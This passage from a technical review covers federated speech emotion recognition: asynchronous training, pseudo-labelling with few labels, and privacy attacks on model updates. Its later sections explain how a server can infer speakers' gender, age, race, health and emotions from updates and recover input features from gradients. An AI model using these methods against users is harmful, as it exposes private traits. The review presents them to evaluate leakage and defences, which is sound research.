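To avoid FedAvg's long waits for slow devices, Mohammadi and colleagues also tried FedAsync on their five small computers. The server mixes in each update as soon as it arrives:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \beta_k)\,w_t + \beta_k\,w_k, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\beta}{1 + \tau_k}$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the number of times the shared model has changed since the client downloaded it, and $\beta$ is the weight of a fresh update. Training to 75% accuracy took about 2,900 seconds instead of 27,000.

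This faster training gave slow devices less influence on the shared model. Their updates arrived less often, and each counted for less because the shared model had changed in the meantime, by seven versions on average for the slowest device and almost none for the two fastest. With $\beta = 0.2$, the two fastest devices supplied 62% of the updates and the slowest 8%. An update that is seven versions old also gets an eighth of the weight of a fresh one, so each fast device had roughly 30 times the influence of the slowest. With $\beta = 0.6$, the two fastest supplied 80% and the slowest 4.5%.

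Mohammadi and colleagues found much lower accuracy on the slow devices, even though all five devices had the same mix of emotions. The fast devices lose more privacy because they send more updates.

Selecting clients for their hardware can have a similar effect. Yüksel scored five simulated devices on processor, memory, training speed and network delay, and let the best three train. Accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 34.8% for three random clients. Adjusting the number of local passes to each device's power raised accuracy to 35.2%. But always answering "neutral" would score 37% on the usual IEMOCAP subset, and training on a single client reached 40%, so this experiment does not show which method is best.

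The time savings in that study are doubtful too. Yüksel reports 36.5% less training time than FedAvg (7.7 seconds versus 12.1), but FedAvg's time had a standard deviation of 8.2 seconds. FedProx, which also used all five clients in every round, took 7.4 seconds.

Pervez and colleagues set the deadline in Fuzzy-FedAvg at eight seconds. The server includes updates that arrive within ten seconds, holds those that take up to 12 for the next round at 90% of their weight, and discards anything later. In a simulation with more realistic device speeds, this cut total training time on IEMOCAP from about 30,100 seconds with FedAvg to 5,200. However, a client that misses the 12-second limit is also excluded from the next two rounds, and a phone that always needs 13 seconds would never contribute to the model. Under FedProx, that phone could send an update based on whatever training it had finished by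 the deadline.

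## Can it be trained when users do not label their emotions?

The methods described so far all learn from labelled speech, but few users will label their recordings. In two studies from 2022, clients used the partly trained model to label most of their own recordings. This recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost through missing labels in one study and about 30% in the other. Both studies relied on some correct labels on every device.

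### Why the labels are missing

A phone keyboard needs no manual labelling, because the next word the user types serves as the label. Emotion recognition has no such feedback, and Tsouvalas and colleagues point out that users often lack the expertise and incentive to label their speech.

When recordings are pooled, developers can pay annotators to listen to them and label the emotions. In federated training, annotators would have to hear recordings that are supposed to stay on the phone. If users labeled a few clips themselves, they would probably report what they felt, which the labels in the standard corpora do not record.

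### Training on the model's own guesses

Tsouvalas and colleagues used self-training, in which the model assigns a pseudo-label to an unlabelled clip and then trains on it as if it were correct. Each client minimises a combined loss:

$$L_k = L_k^{\text{labelled}} + \beta\, L_k^{\text{unlabelled}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the client's labelled clips. The second is the same loss on its unlabelled clips, with pseudo-labels in place of real ones, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Each local step uses one labelled batch and one unlabelled batch, and the server combines the clients' models with FedAvg.

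Most of the design goes into deciding which guesses to trust. Suppose the model gives an unlabelled clip the scores in the table. The ordinary conversion to probabilities makes it 83% sure of anger. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the client first divides every score $z_c$ by a temperature $T$, here 2:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Emotion | Score | Ordinary probability | Probability with $T = 2$ |
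|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 4 | 83% | 58% |
| Happy | 2 | 11% | 21% |
| Neutral | 1 | 4% | 13% |
| Sad | 0 | 2% | 8% |

The order stays the same but the lead shrinks. The client accepts "angry" only if 58% is above a threshold, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training. The formula printed in the paper would instead start at 0.4 and fall to 0, so it is probably a misprint. A version that matches the text is

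$$\tau = 0.9 - 0.2\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(C + C_k)}{2R}\right)$$

where $R$ is the planned number of rounds, $C$ the number completed and $C_k$ the number in which this client took part. For a client that joins 80 of 100 rounds, the threshold passes 0.58 at round 33. Before then the client would train on this clip as angry. From then on it would reject the label, unless the model had become surer in the meantime.

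Softening makes these thresholds stricter than they look. If the other three emotions are equally likely, a softened probability of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary probability of 0.75, and 0.9 corresponds to 0.996.

Training on many pseudo-labels can help, even though each one comes from the model itself and so adds no new information about its clip. The training moves the boundaries between emotions away from regions where clips are densely packed, which works if clips with the same emotion sound alike.

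### Results with a tenth of the labels

Tsouvalas and colleagues removed 90% of the labels from IEMOCAP, keeping the emotions in their original proportions. In the tests on new speakers, this left about 235 labelled clips. With one speaker per device, each device had about 29 labelled clips, roughly three of them angry. The table gives UAR in per cent.

| Test speakers | How clips were divided | All labels | 10% of labels | 10% plus pseudo-labels | Gain (points) |
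|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Randomly | 60.52 | 46.72 | 53.94 | 7.22 |
| New | By speaker | 59.55 | 46.55 | 56.83 | 10.28 |
| Known | Randomly | 64.78 | 51.58 | 59.04 | 7.46 |
| Known | By speaker | 62.79 | 49.97 | 59.72 | 9.75 |

The average gain was 8.67 points, compared with an average loss of 13.2 points from removing the labels. Pseudo-labels helped more when each device held one person's speech. Perhaps a model that has just trained on someone's voice labels that voice better, but without standard deviations, the difference could be due to chance.

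Some of the gain may also come from extra training steps rather than from the pseudo-labels. Tsouvalas and colleagues report no control for this, but *B-GRPO* (2026), a study of pooled training, does. Its model trained first on half of each of five corpora with labels, then on the other half without labels, counting only predictions with a probability above 0.5. The average F1 score rose from 38.3% to 44.2%. Extending the first stage to the same total training time, without the unlabelled clips, raised the score to 40.8%, about two fifths of the improvement.

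### Ten views of each clip

Feng and Narayanan added a second test in Semi-FedSER. A client makes ten slightly altered copies of an utterance's features by multiplying each number by a random factor near 1 and adding a little noise. The model predicts an emotion for each copy, again with a temperature of 2, and the client averages the ten sets of probabilities.

The client accepts the top emotion as the label if its average probability is above a threshold and the predictions have a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first 300 of 500 rounds. The limit on standard deviation is meant to exclude predictions that change under a little noise, because they probably lie near a boundary between emotions. It is so strict that the client would reject the label if half the copies gave anger 57% and the other half 59%, a standard deviation of 0.01.

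The model then trains to predict the same emotion from a more heavily altered copy. To keep the emotions balanced, a client adds at most one pseudo-label per emotion in each local pass.

Feng and Narayanan tested this with labels on 20% and 40% of the training clips, or about 12 and 24 labelled clips per client on IEMOCAP. The table shows UAR in per cent. All the models used SCAFFOLD.

| Corpus | Features | All labels | 20% of labels | 20% plus pseudo-labels | 40% of labels | 40% plus pseudo-labels |
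|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Emo-Base | 61.3 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| IEMOCAP | APC | 66.2 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| IEMOCAP | DeCoAR 2.0 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| IEMOCAP | TERA | 64.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| IEMOCAP | DistilHuBERT | 67.8 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| MSP-Improv | Emo-Base | 47.7 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| MSP-Improv | APC | 52.9 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
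| MSP-Improv | DeCoAR 2.0 | 53.4 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MSP-Improv | TERA | 53.8 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| MSP-Improv | DistilHuBERT | 55.4 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 53.7 |

Pseudo-labels raised the score in 19 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points with 20% of labels and 0.8 with 40%. The exception was Emo-Base on IEMOCAP with 40% of labels, where the score fell by 0.09 points. With pseudo-labels, Emo-Base on IEMOCAP also scored 0.6 points lower with 40% of labels than with 20%, which suggests how noisy the scores are. The gains are consistent in direction, but most are too small to mean much individually.

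Feng and Narayanan describe results with 20% of the labels as similar to those with all of them, comparing 63.11% with 66.70% for APC features on IEMOCAP. They call 66.70% the federated score, but their table lists it as the pooled score and gives the federated score as 66.21%. The shortfall of about three points is larger than most of the gains from pseudo-labelling.

Real labels helped more than pseudo-labels. Increasing the share of labelled clips from 20% to 40%, without any pseudo-labels, raised the average score by 2.6 points. On IEMOCAP, each client would need to label about a dozen more clips.

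The gains are much smaller than in the study by Tsouvalas and colleagues, probably because there was less lost performance to recover. Their network had to learn its features from a couple of hundred labelled clips. Feng and Narayanan trained only a small classifier on fixed features, and removing 80% of the labels lowered its score by five points on average. The drop was less than three points even with Emo-Base, which involves no pretraining.

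### How much do wrong labels hurt?

A model with a UAR of about 47%, like those trained on a tenth of the labels, would mislabel on average around half the clips of each emotion if it labelled every clip. Zhang and colleagues tested deliberately wrong labels with error rates up to about that level. They set a probability for each possible mix-up, such as labelling an angry clip as happy, and made it zero for about 40% of them. The table shows the loss in F1 score compared with correct labels, with standard deviations in brackets.

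| Share of labels wrong | Loss on IEMOCAP (points) | Loss on CREMA-D (points) | Rounds to reach 65% on CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.38 (4.10) | 0.39 (2.85) | 112 |
| 30% | 9.64 (1.91) | 4.68 (1.16) | Not reached in 200 |
| 50% | 19.43 (6.53) | 8.68 (3.76) | Not reached in 200 |

With correct labels, the model reached 65% accuracy on CREMA-D in about 86 rounds. With half the labels wrong, it still ended at about 60%. This can happen because, if half the angry clips keep their label and the rest are divided between happy and sad, "angry" is still the most common label for an angry voice. On IEMOCAP, with the same share of wrong labels, the model reached only about 34%, not far above guessing.

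Errors in pseudo-labels are likely to do more damage than these random errors, because a model makes the same mistake on similar clips. If it mistakes one woman's excited speech for anger, it will mislabel most of her excited clips, leaving too few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

### How mistakes reinforce themselves

Suppose the correct label for the clip in the worked example was happiness. Training on the pseudo-label raises the score for anger and lowers the score for happiness, so the model makes the same mistake with higher confidence. By round 33, the threshold would have excluded the original prediction, but the model's confidence may have risen enough to pass it. A rising threshold therefore removes predictions whose confidence stays low, but it can keep early mistakes that training has reinforced.

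In Semi-FedSER's pseudocode, a client that accepts a label for a clip removes the clip from the unlabelled set and never reconsiders it. The rule of adding a label for each emotion is also a weakness, because each client in that experiment lacked one of the four emotions, so every pseudo-label it accepted for the missing emotion was wrong. Neither study reports what share of accepted pseudo-labels was correct, which would show how serious these problems are.

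A model training on pseudo-labels can also settle on a few emotions and ignore the others. *MI-Fuse* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) describes this problem, called class collapse, and counters it with a loss term that rewards an even spread of predictions across emotions. On a phone where most speech is neutral, that term would push the model to label some neutral speech as angry or sad.

*Cooperative Pseudo Labeling for Unsupervised Federated Classification* (2025) describes a way to balance the labels across clients instead, and tests it on images. Clients estimate how many examples of each category they have, and the server decides how many pseudo-labels of each category every client should use. In emotion recognition, those estimates would reveal to the server roughly how often each user sounds angry.

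*FedUDG* (2026) warns that even correct pseudo-labels may reinforce shortcuts specific to one client's data. If someone is mostly angry while driving, for example, the model could learn to associate road noise with anger.

### If only the server has labels

A few correct labels on every device help keep self-training accurate, but a phone service would not have them. More realistically, the developer would keep a labelled corpus on the server and the clients would have no labels. Neither of the 2022 emotion studies tested this arrangement.

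Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues (*A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR*, 2026) tested semi-supervised federated training for speech recognition in a simulation at Apple. The server had 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, and the clients had 860 hours without transcripts. After each round, with probability $p$, the server trained the shared model on some of its transcribed speech. With $p = 0$, training broke down as errors built up. With $p = 0.1$, training was unstable and ended with a word error rate of 12.8%. With $p$ at 0.2 or more, the rate was between 10% and 11%.

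Wrong labels might do less harm in emotion recognition, since each clip has only one label and errors cannot accumulate along a transcript. A confidence threshold, which Bae and colleagues did not use, might also have prevented some of the damage. But their server and clients had the same kind of speech. When the server had TED talks and the clients had audiobooks, training diverged under one of their labelling methods, even when the model also trained regularly on labelled speech. Training worked when the two corpora were swapped. The gap would be wider for an emotion service, with acted scenes on the server and everyday talk on the phones.

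### Larger models as labellers

A bigger model that already recognises emotions could label clips on the device, so that the small model would not have to learn from its own labels. The easiest way is to transcribe the speech and give the text to a language model. *Can Large Language Models Aid in Annotating Speech Emotional Data?* (2023) found that labels from text alone did not generalise well. *MELT* (2025) reports more success with GPT-4o, which produced labels without access to the audio. But *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) gives a reason for caution about labelling from text. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so "I'm fine" reads the same however the speaker says it.

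Models that take audio directly avoid this in principle. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models of about seven billion parameters on 35 emotion corpora without further training. Even with the best of five prompts, both scored below ordinary trained classifiers on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. Changing the prompt moved one model's F1 score by more than 20 points on 11 corpora.

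*Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence as well as the accuracy of six audio language models, using podcast speech and eight emotions. The best model had an F1 score of 31.1%. All six models' probabilities were further from listeners' votes than a constant answer based on how common each emotion is. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore be a poor filter for their labels, at least until someone recalibrated the models on labelled speech. The best model also kept 84% of its score when given only the transcript, so it relied mostly on the words.

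A specialised labeller by Bellver-Soler and colleagues did better, reaching 38.3% with much more reliable probabilities. They trained a module of 6.2 million parameters on top of frozen speech and text encoders. The whole system has 2.2 billion parameters, which is still a lot for a phone. It also needed listeners' votes on 169,000 podcast clips, but a developer can collect those once, from public recordings, without using users' speech.

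Huang and colleagues showed that a small model can outperform the large model whose labels it was trained on. They combined labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of a small classifier trained on another corpus, giving more weight to whichever model's labels were more consistent across repeated queries. Averaged over six pairs of corpora, the model trained on the combined labels had a UAR of 58.4%, compared with 53.7% for Gemini and 49.6% for the original classifier. Training on Gemini's labels alone gave 54.5%. The training was not federated, and it required sending every clip to Google five times, which would defeat the purpose of keeping recordings on the phone.

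The same method could run privately if the labeller were on the device. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 GB if compressed to four bits per parameter. A phone that can run such a model could also use it to recognise emotions directly, so training a second model would be worthwhile only if the second were faster or, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, more accurate.

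## What can model updates reveal about a speaker's personal traits?

A client computes its update from its recordings, so the update contains information about the speaker's voice. In experiments on three corpora, an attacker who saw a single update guessed the client's gender correctly 70% to 97% of the time, against about 50% by chance. A later study on CREMA-D found similar success with age and race. The attack clearly works on small emotion classifiers, but its success rates are uncertain because two of the corpora have only 10 and 12 speakers. There is much less evidence about attacks on larger models or attacks that infer a speaker's health.

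### Who could see an update

The most obvious attacker is the server. Researchers usually assume an "honest but curious" server, which runs the training as agreed but also studies the updates it receives. Someone who broke into the server or intercepted its traffic could study them too. Feng and colleagues assume this attacker cannot access the recordings but knows everything about the model and its settings, including the learning rate, batch size and number of local passes. An attacker could realistically know these details, because every client needs them to train and the attacker could join as a client.

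Other clients see less, because they receive only the shared model. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker in this position in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. The attacker subtracts one version of the shared model from the next and removes its own contribution, which leaves the combined update of everyone else. On photographs, the attack weakened once more than about a dozen participants trained together. Many emotion recognition simulations combine fewer than ten clients per round, so they would offer little such protection. A phone service could combine hundreds, but this would not protect users from the server unless a method such as secure aggregation hid their individual updates.

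### How the attack works

The attacker needs examples of updates from people of known gender, and gets them by imitating the victim's training on public data:

1. The attacker takes public corpora of emotional speech, treats their speakers as clients and runs federated training with the same network and settings as the real service. Feng and colleagues trained five of these shadow models, each on 80% of the data from two corpora.
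2. The attacker saves the clients' updates from every round and labels each one with the speaker's gender.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict gender from an update.
4. The attacker runs the classifier on an update from the real service.

With FedSGD, the update is already a gradient. With FedAvg, the attacker subtracts the returned parameters from those the server sent and divides by the number of local steps, $S$, and the learning rate:

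$$\tilde{g}_k = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^{k}}{S\eta}$$

If the server sends a client a parameter of 0.4000 and the client returns it as 0.3994 after three steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, the average gradient was 0.0006 / 0.0015 = 0.4. With SCAFFOLD, an attacker would not need this calculation, because clients send an estimate of their average gradient as part of the correction.

The attack classifier treats the changes in each layer's weights as a grid, like an image, and processes the grid with a small convolutional network. It makes a separate prediction from each layer, then averages the predictions, counting those from larger layers more heavily.

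### Results for gender

Feng and colleagues attacked each of the three corpora in turn, using the other two for shadow training. For every client, they picked a random update from any point in training and guessed the gender from it, repeating this ten times. The table gives the average success rates over six sets of acoustic features, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Corpus under attack | Speakers in it | Speakers the attacker learned from | FedSGD (%) | FedAvg (%) |
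|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 103 | 88.3 (82.0–94.7) | 87.2 (78.7–93.7) |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 22 | 79.5 (73.4–86.7) | 78.4 (70.4–83.9) |
| MSP-Improv | 12 | 101 | 93.2 (88.5–96.9) | 87.0 (80.3–93.7) |

Always guessing "male" would be right for half the speakers in IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv and 53% of those in CREMA-D. All 36 results are well above these rates. The attacker had no recordings of the victims and no speech from the corpus under attack, so the classifier must have learned something about gender that carries over to new people and new recording conditions.

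The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because the ten clients made from each IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv speaker share one voice and so are not independent. If an attack were right about nine speakers out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 56% to almost 100%. If it were right about 80% of the 91 speakers in CREMA-D, the interval would run from about 70% to 88%. CREMA-D therefore gives the most precise estimate, which is also the lowest.

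Feng and colleagues suggest that CREMA-D is harder to attack because more speakers produce more varied updates. But the attacker had only 22 people to learn from in that case, compared with more than 100 in the others. If that smaller number is the reason, an attacker with more public speech would do better on CREMA-D too.

They also recommend FedAvg as a partial defence, since the attack did worse against it in 15 of 18 comparisons. The average gap is only about one point on IEMOCAP and CREMA-D, though it is six on MSP-Improv. In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) reused the trained attack on new FedAvg runs, with two of the feature sets and no added noise, and it predicted gender with a UAR of 78.4% to 93.2%. Those results differ by up to six points from the earlier ones for the same corpus,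 features and layer, so a gap of one point means very little. Longer local training than in these experiments might blur the gradient much more.

The choice of acoustic features seems to matter more than the choice between FedSGD and FedAvg. The next table averages Feng and colleagues' results over the three corpora and both training schemes.

| Features | UAR for emotion (%) | Gender guessed correctly (%) |
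|---|---|---|
| Emo-Base | 58.1 | 84.5 |
| APC | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| Vq-APC | 60.7 | 78.9 |
| NPC | 59.6 | 90.4 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 63.5 | 84.5 |
| TERA | 61.2 | 87.8 |

Updates based on NPC features leaked more about the speaker than those based on Vq-APC in all six comparisons, by 8 to 15 points, and did not improve emotion recognition. DeCoAR 2.0 gave the best emotion recognition and leaked no more than the hand-designed Emo-Base features. So leakage doesn't simply rise with accuracy, and a developer could reduce it somewhat by testing several encoders for leakage before choosing one.

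Gender is one of the easiest traits to hear in a voice. In *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), openly available audio language models inferred gender from recordings with an average accuracy of 92.9%. An attack that can infer gender from model updates may therefore fail on traits that are harder to hear.

### Why the first layer leaks most

Feng and colleagues also ran the attack on each layer's update separately. The table gives averages over the same 18 combinations of corpus and features, with ranges in brackets.

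| Layer of the emotion classifier | FedSGD (%) | FedAvg (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 86.9 (73.2–96.8) | 84.3 (70.2–94.0) |
| Second hidden layer | 68.8 (59.9–80.6) | 57.1 (52.3–61.1) |
| Output layer | 59.7 (55.2–65.1) | 54.0 (49.5–58.8) |

The first layer alone does as well as all three together, partly because it contains 80% to 88% of the parameters and so gets most of the weight in the weighted average.

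The mathematics of a gradient explains why this layer carries so much of the input. Melis and colleagues point out that the gradient for a layer's weights is the error passed back from above multiplied by the layer's own inputs. For a single utterance, the gradient for the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the feature and $\delta_j$ is the error at the unit. Suppose two features have the values 0.5 and −1.2, and the errors at two units are 0.2 and −0.1. The gradients are 0.10 and −0.24 for one unit and −0.05 and 0.12 for the other. In both, the second number is −2.4 times the first, exactly as in the features. Every unit therefore has a scaled copy of the input. In the first layer that input comes from the speech, whereas later layers receive numbers that the network has already begun to reshape for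 recognising emotion.

A real update averages these products over many utterances, which blurs the copies but leaves a pattern. Feng and colleagues rescaled each speaker's features so that every feature averaged zero, so the pattern can't simply be that men have lower voices. The rescaling preserves how the features vary together and how they change with emotion. If anger showed mostly as loudness in one group and mostly as high pitch in another, the groups' updates would change different weights. Some of the leak may therefore come from differences that an emotion recogniser has to learn.

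Melis and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late layers in face recognition. They trained a network to tell men from women, then tried to infer other traits from its updates. Their attack perfectly separated batches of photographs of Black people from other batches, although race had almost no correlation with gender in the data. Plots of the layers' outputs showed that the early layers grouped the photographs by race and the last layer grouped them by gender.

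The low scores for later layers may also reflect a weakness in the attack used on speech. The hidden units of a network have no fixed order, so unit 17 in a shadow model may correspond to unit 90 in the real one. In the first layer, the input features are in the same order in every model. In the second, neither the inputs nor the units are in a matching order unless all the models started from the same random values, and Feng and colleagues don't state whether theirs did. Melis and colleagues avoided the problem by computing their labelled examples from the victim's current model, which any server could do. With that change, the later layers of an emotion recogniser might leak more than the table shows. Even without it, the second layer reached 80.6% in one FedSGD run.

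*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) presents a theorem on the trade-off between how much a set of features helps with its intended task and how much it reveals about other attributes, which gives a reason to expect some leakage from any useful model. Results from a repeat of the attack by Melis and colleagues agreed with the theorem. For at least one sensitive attribute, the attacker gained more from the gradients than the features contributed to the intended task, and gained even more from the features themselves. This is a concern for FedProto and similar methods, whose clients send averages of features instead of gradients, although averaging over several utterances would hide some detail.

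Feng and colleagues also write that raising the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes the attack stronger. Their published numbers can't support this, because the table of dropout results repeats the layer results in 107 of 108 cells. It therefore lists UARs of up to 97% for emotion recognition, far above anything their models achieved. The claim may be true, but the correct figures are needed to support it.

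### Age and race

*Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to age and race. They used CREMA-D, FedAvg and the same small classifier, with 30 speakers for shadow training and the rest as victims. Their success rate is the share of the attacker's guesses of each group that were right, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. They also report mean recall over groups, which is UAR applied to traits instead of emotions.

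The groups in CREMA-D are uneven in size, so the last column of the table gives the largest group's share as a baseline for these results. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists the number of clips from each group. The ranges cover three random divisions of the data, with no defence applied.

| Trait | Success rate (%) | Mean recall (%) | Largest group in CREMA-D |
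|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 82–85 | 80–84 | Male, 53% |
| Age | 85–86 | 84–87 | 20 to 35 years, 56% |
| Race | 82–85 | 78–85 | Caucasian, 67% |

(Tan and colleagues give both race columns the same heading. The table assumes that they are in the same order as for the other traits.)

The success rate for race was 82% to 85%, but an attacker who always answered "Caucasian" would be right for about 67% of the clips. Mean recall is a fairer measure because always giving the same answer scores only 50% with two groups and 33% with three. Tan and colleagues don't state how they grouped ages or races, but a mean recall of 78% or more is far above chance with any number of groups.

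Surprisingly, age and race were as easy to infer as gender. If the 30 shadow speakers resembled the corpus, only about six were 50 or older and about ten were not Caucasian, which gives the attacker very few people from whom to learn how each group sounds. The test also used only 100 updates, so each success rate has a standard error of nearly four percentage points even if the updates were independent. Finally, the attacker had speech from the same corpus as the victims, with the same sentences recorded in the same way. An attacker relying on other corpora, as in the experiments on gender, would probably do worse.

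### Larger models, health and mood

These emotion classifiers were small networks on top of fixed features. The closest test of larger models comes from speech recognition. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper) on one utterance from each speaker, then tried to infer the speakers' traits from the changed parameters.

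Their attack is much simpler than the one on emotion recognisers. It reduces each block of parameters to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, which turns Whisper's 244 million parameters into 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages these numbers over people with a trait and over people without it, and assigns a new speaker to the nearer average. Every test had two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

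| Trait | Speakers | wav2vec 2.0 (%) | HuBERT (%) | Whisper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 200 (50 tested) | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or non-native accent | 200 (50 tested) | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Dysarthria or none | 15 | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Calm or angry | 24 | 52 | 67 | 83 |
| Happy or sad | 24 | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Calm or fearful | 24 | 46 | 48 | 73 |

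Gender inference was close to chance here, although gender leaked readily from emotion classifiers. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that training changes a model little when the speaker's kind of voice was common in the pretraining data, and a lot when it was rare. The pretraining data included many men and women but few foreign accents.

They tested this explanation on accents. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 could distinguish ten accents with at least 90% accuracy. After they trained the shared model on just 137 recordings with those accents, the attack's accuracy was at most 20% for each accent, compared with 10% for guessing. For five accents left out of the extra training, the attack still recognised the accents of 79% to 100% of speakers. If this holds for other traits, people whose voices are rarest in the pretraining data have the least privacy.

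The explanation fits age less well, since the pretraining speech came from adults and presumably included both age groups. It would be odd if an attack that can barely tell men from women could separate men of 21 from men of 40 without error. Perhaps the recordings of the two groups also differed in some other way, such as equipment or background noise. The poor result for gender is also open to doubt, because reducing each block to four summary numbers hides which parameters changed. The more detailed attack on emotion classifiers might find gender in these updates as well.

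For dysarthria, the highest accuracy was 81%, from a test with only 15 speakers, eight of whom had the condition. The condition would be much rarer among users of a real service. Suppose 100 users in 10,000 have dysarthria and the attack is right 81% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. It would correctly flag 81 users and wrongly flag 1,881, so only 4% of the flagged users would have the condition. Such an attack could narrow a search but could not diagnose anyone. A mistaken label might still harm the person given it.

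A server that receives many updates from the same person could also look for changes over time. Melis and colleagues scored each update in turn and could tell when a particular person began to appear in someone's photographs. Continuous training on speech might similarly reveal when illness began to change a user's voice, but this remains untested.

These models were learning to transcribe words, without any emotion labels. With Whisper, the attack still told calm speech from angry speech in 83% of cases, or about 40 of 48 utterances. All the actors spoke the same sentence, which makes the task easier than with everyday speech, and the other two models mostly leaked little. Even so, training a federated speech model without emotion labels does not guarantee that its updates will not reveal how users feel.

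In Al-Ali and colleagues' layer-by-layer test of wav2vec 2.0, age leaked from every layer, and some middle and late layers gave better results for anger and dysarthria than the whole model did. With so few speakers, the best of a dozen layers will look good partly by chance. Still, the result suggests that the first layer may not be the only one that needs protection once clients fine-tune an encoder.

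### The emotions themselves

The server can learn about a user's moods more directly from updates to an emotion recogniser's output layer. For each emotion, the gradient of the layer's offset equals the average probability the model gives that emotion minus the emotion's share of the client's clips, so a server that knows the model can estimate that share.

At the start of training, a four-emotion model gives each emotion a probability of roughly 25%. Suppose a client's batch has 14 angry clips and six neutral ones. The gradients for the four offsets are then:

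| Emotion | Average probability | Actual share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Happy | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Sad | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Subtracting each gradient from 0.25 gives the exact mix of emotions. Later in training, the model's probabilities depend on the client's speech, so the server would have to estimate them by running the model on public recordings. FedAvg would make the result even less precise because it combines several steps. Feng and colleagues left attacks on the labels to future work, so it is unclear how accurate such estimates would be in practice.

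This leak is arguably worse than the leak of gender, which many users have already disclosed to the service. It can also happen even if users don't label their own speech. If a phone trains on pseudo-labels, the server can use the same calculation to find the mix of emotions that the model assigned to the user's recordings.

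## Can the speech itself or the speaker's identity be recovered?

Researchers have rebuilt intelligible speech from a keyword spotter's gradients and identified speakers from the updates of speech recognisers. Most of these attacks assumed conditions that favour the attacker, such as an update from one short clip. Nobody appears to have published a gradient inversion attack on an emotion recogniser. Many emotion classifiers train on a summary of each utterance, which contains too little information to rebuild most speech but still carries the speaker's traits.

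### Searching for an input that fits

Gradient inversion works backwards from an update to data that could have produced it. The attacker knows the model, makes up an input $x'$, computes its gradient and compares the result with the client's gradient $g$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d\big(\nabla_w L(x', y),\, g\big) + \lambda\, r(x')$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients and $y$ is the label. The term $r$ penalises implausible inputs, such as spectrograms with abrupt jumps between neighbouring points, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker adjusts $x'$ thousands of times to bring the gradients closer. The label is easy to find if the update comes from one clip, because the output layer's offset gradient is negative only for the correct emotion.

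A close gradient match doesn't guarantee the right answer, since different inputs can have similar gradients and the search can get stuck. *SPEAR++* (2025) notes that most leading attacks recover data only approximately and without guarantees. A failed search also doesn't prove that the gradient was safe.

### When no search is needed

A fully connected layer can give away its input directly. The gradient for the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$ is the unit's error $\delta_j$ times the feature $x_i$, which helps explain why the first layer leaks gender. The unit adds its offset $b_j$ without multiplying it by anything, so the offset's gradient is the error itself. Dividing one gradient by the other gives the feature:

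$$x_i = \frac{\delta_j x_i}{\delta_j} = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ji}}{\partial L/\partial b_j}$$

This works for any unit where $\delta_j$ is not zero. Dividing the weight gradients from the earlier example, 0.10 and −0.24, by an offset gradient of 0.2 recovers the two features, 0.5 and −1.2. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) traces this rule to work from 2018. If an emotion classifier starts with a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single utterance would therefore give the server that utterance's exact features.

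With a batch, the client averages the gradients of several utterances, and the same division gives

$$\frac{\sum_n \delta_j^{(n)} x_i^{(n)}}{\sum_n \delta_j^{(n)}}$$

where $n$ counts the utterances. This is a mixture whose weights the attacker can't see. If a feature is 0.5 in one utterance and −0.4 in another, and the errors at a unit are 0.2 and 0.1, the division gives 0.2. At a unit with errors of −0.1 and 0.3, it gives −0.85, which is outside the range of both values.

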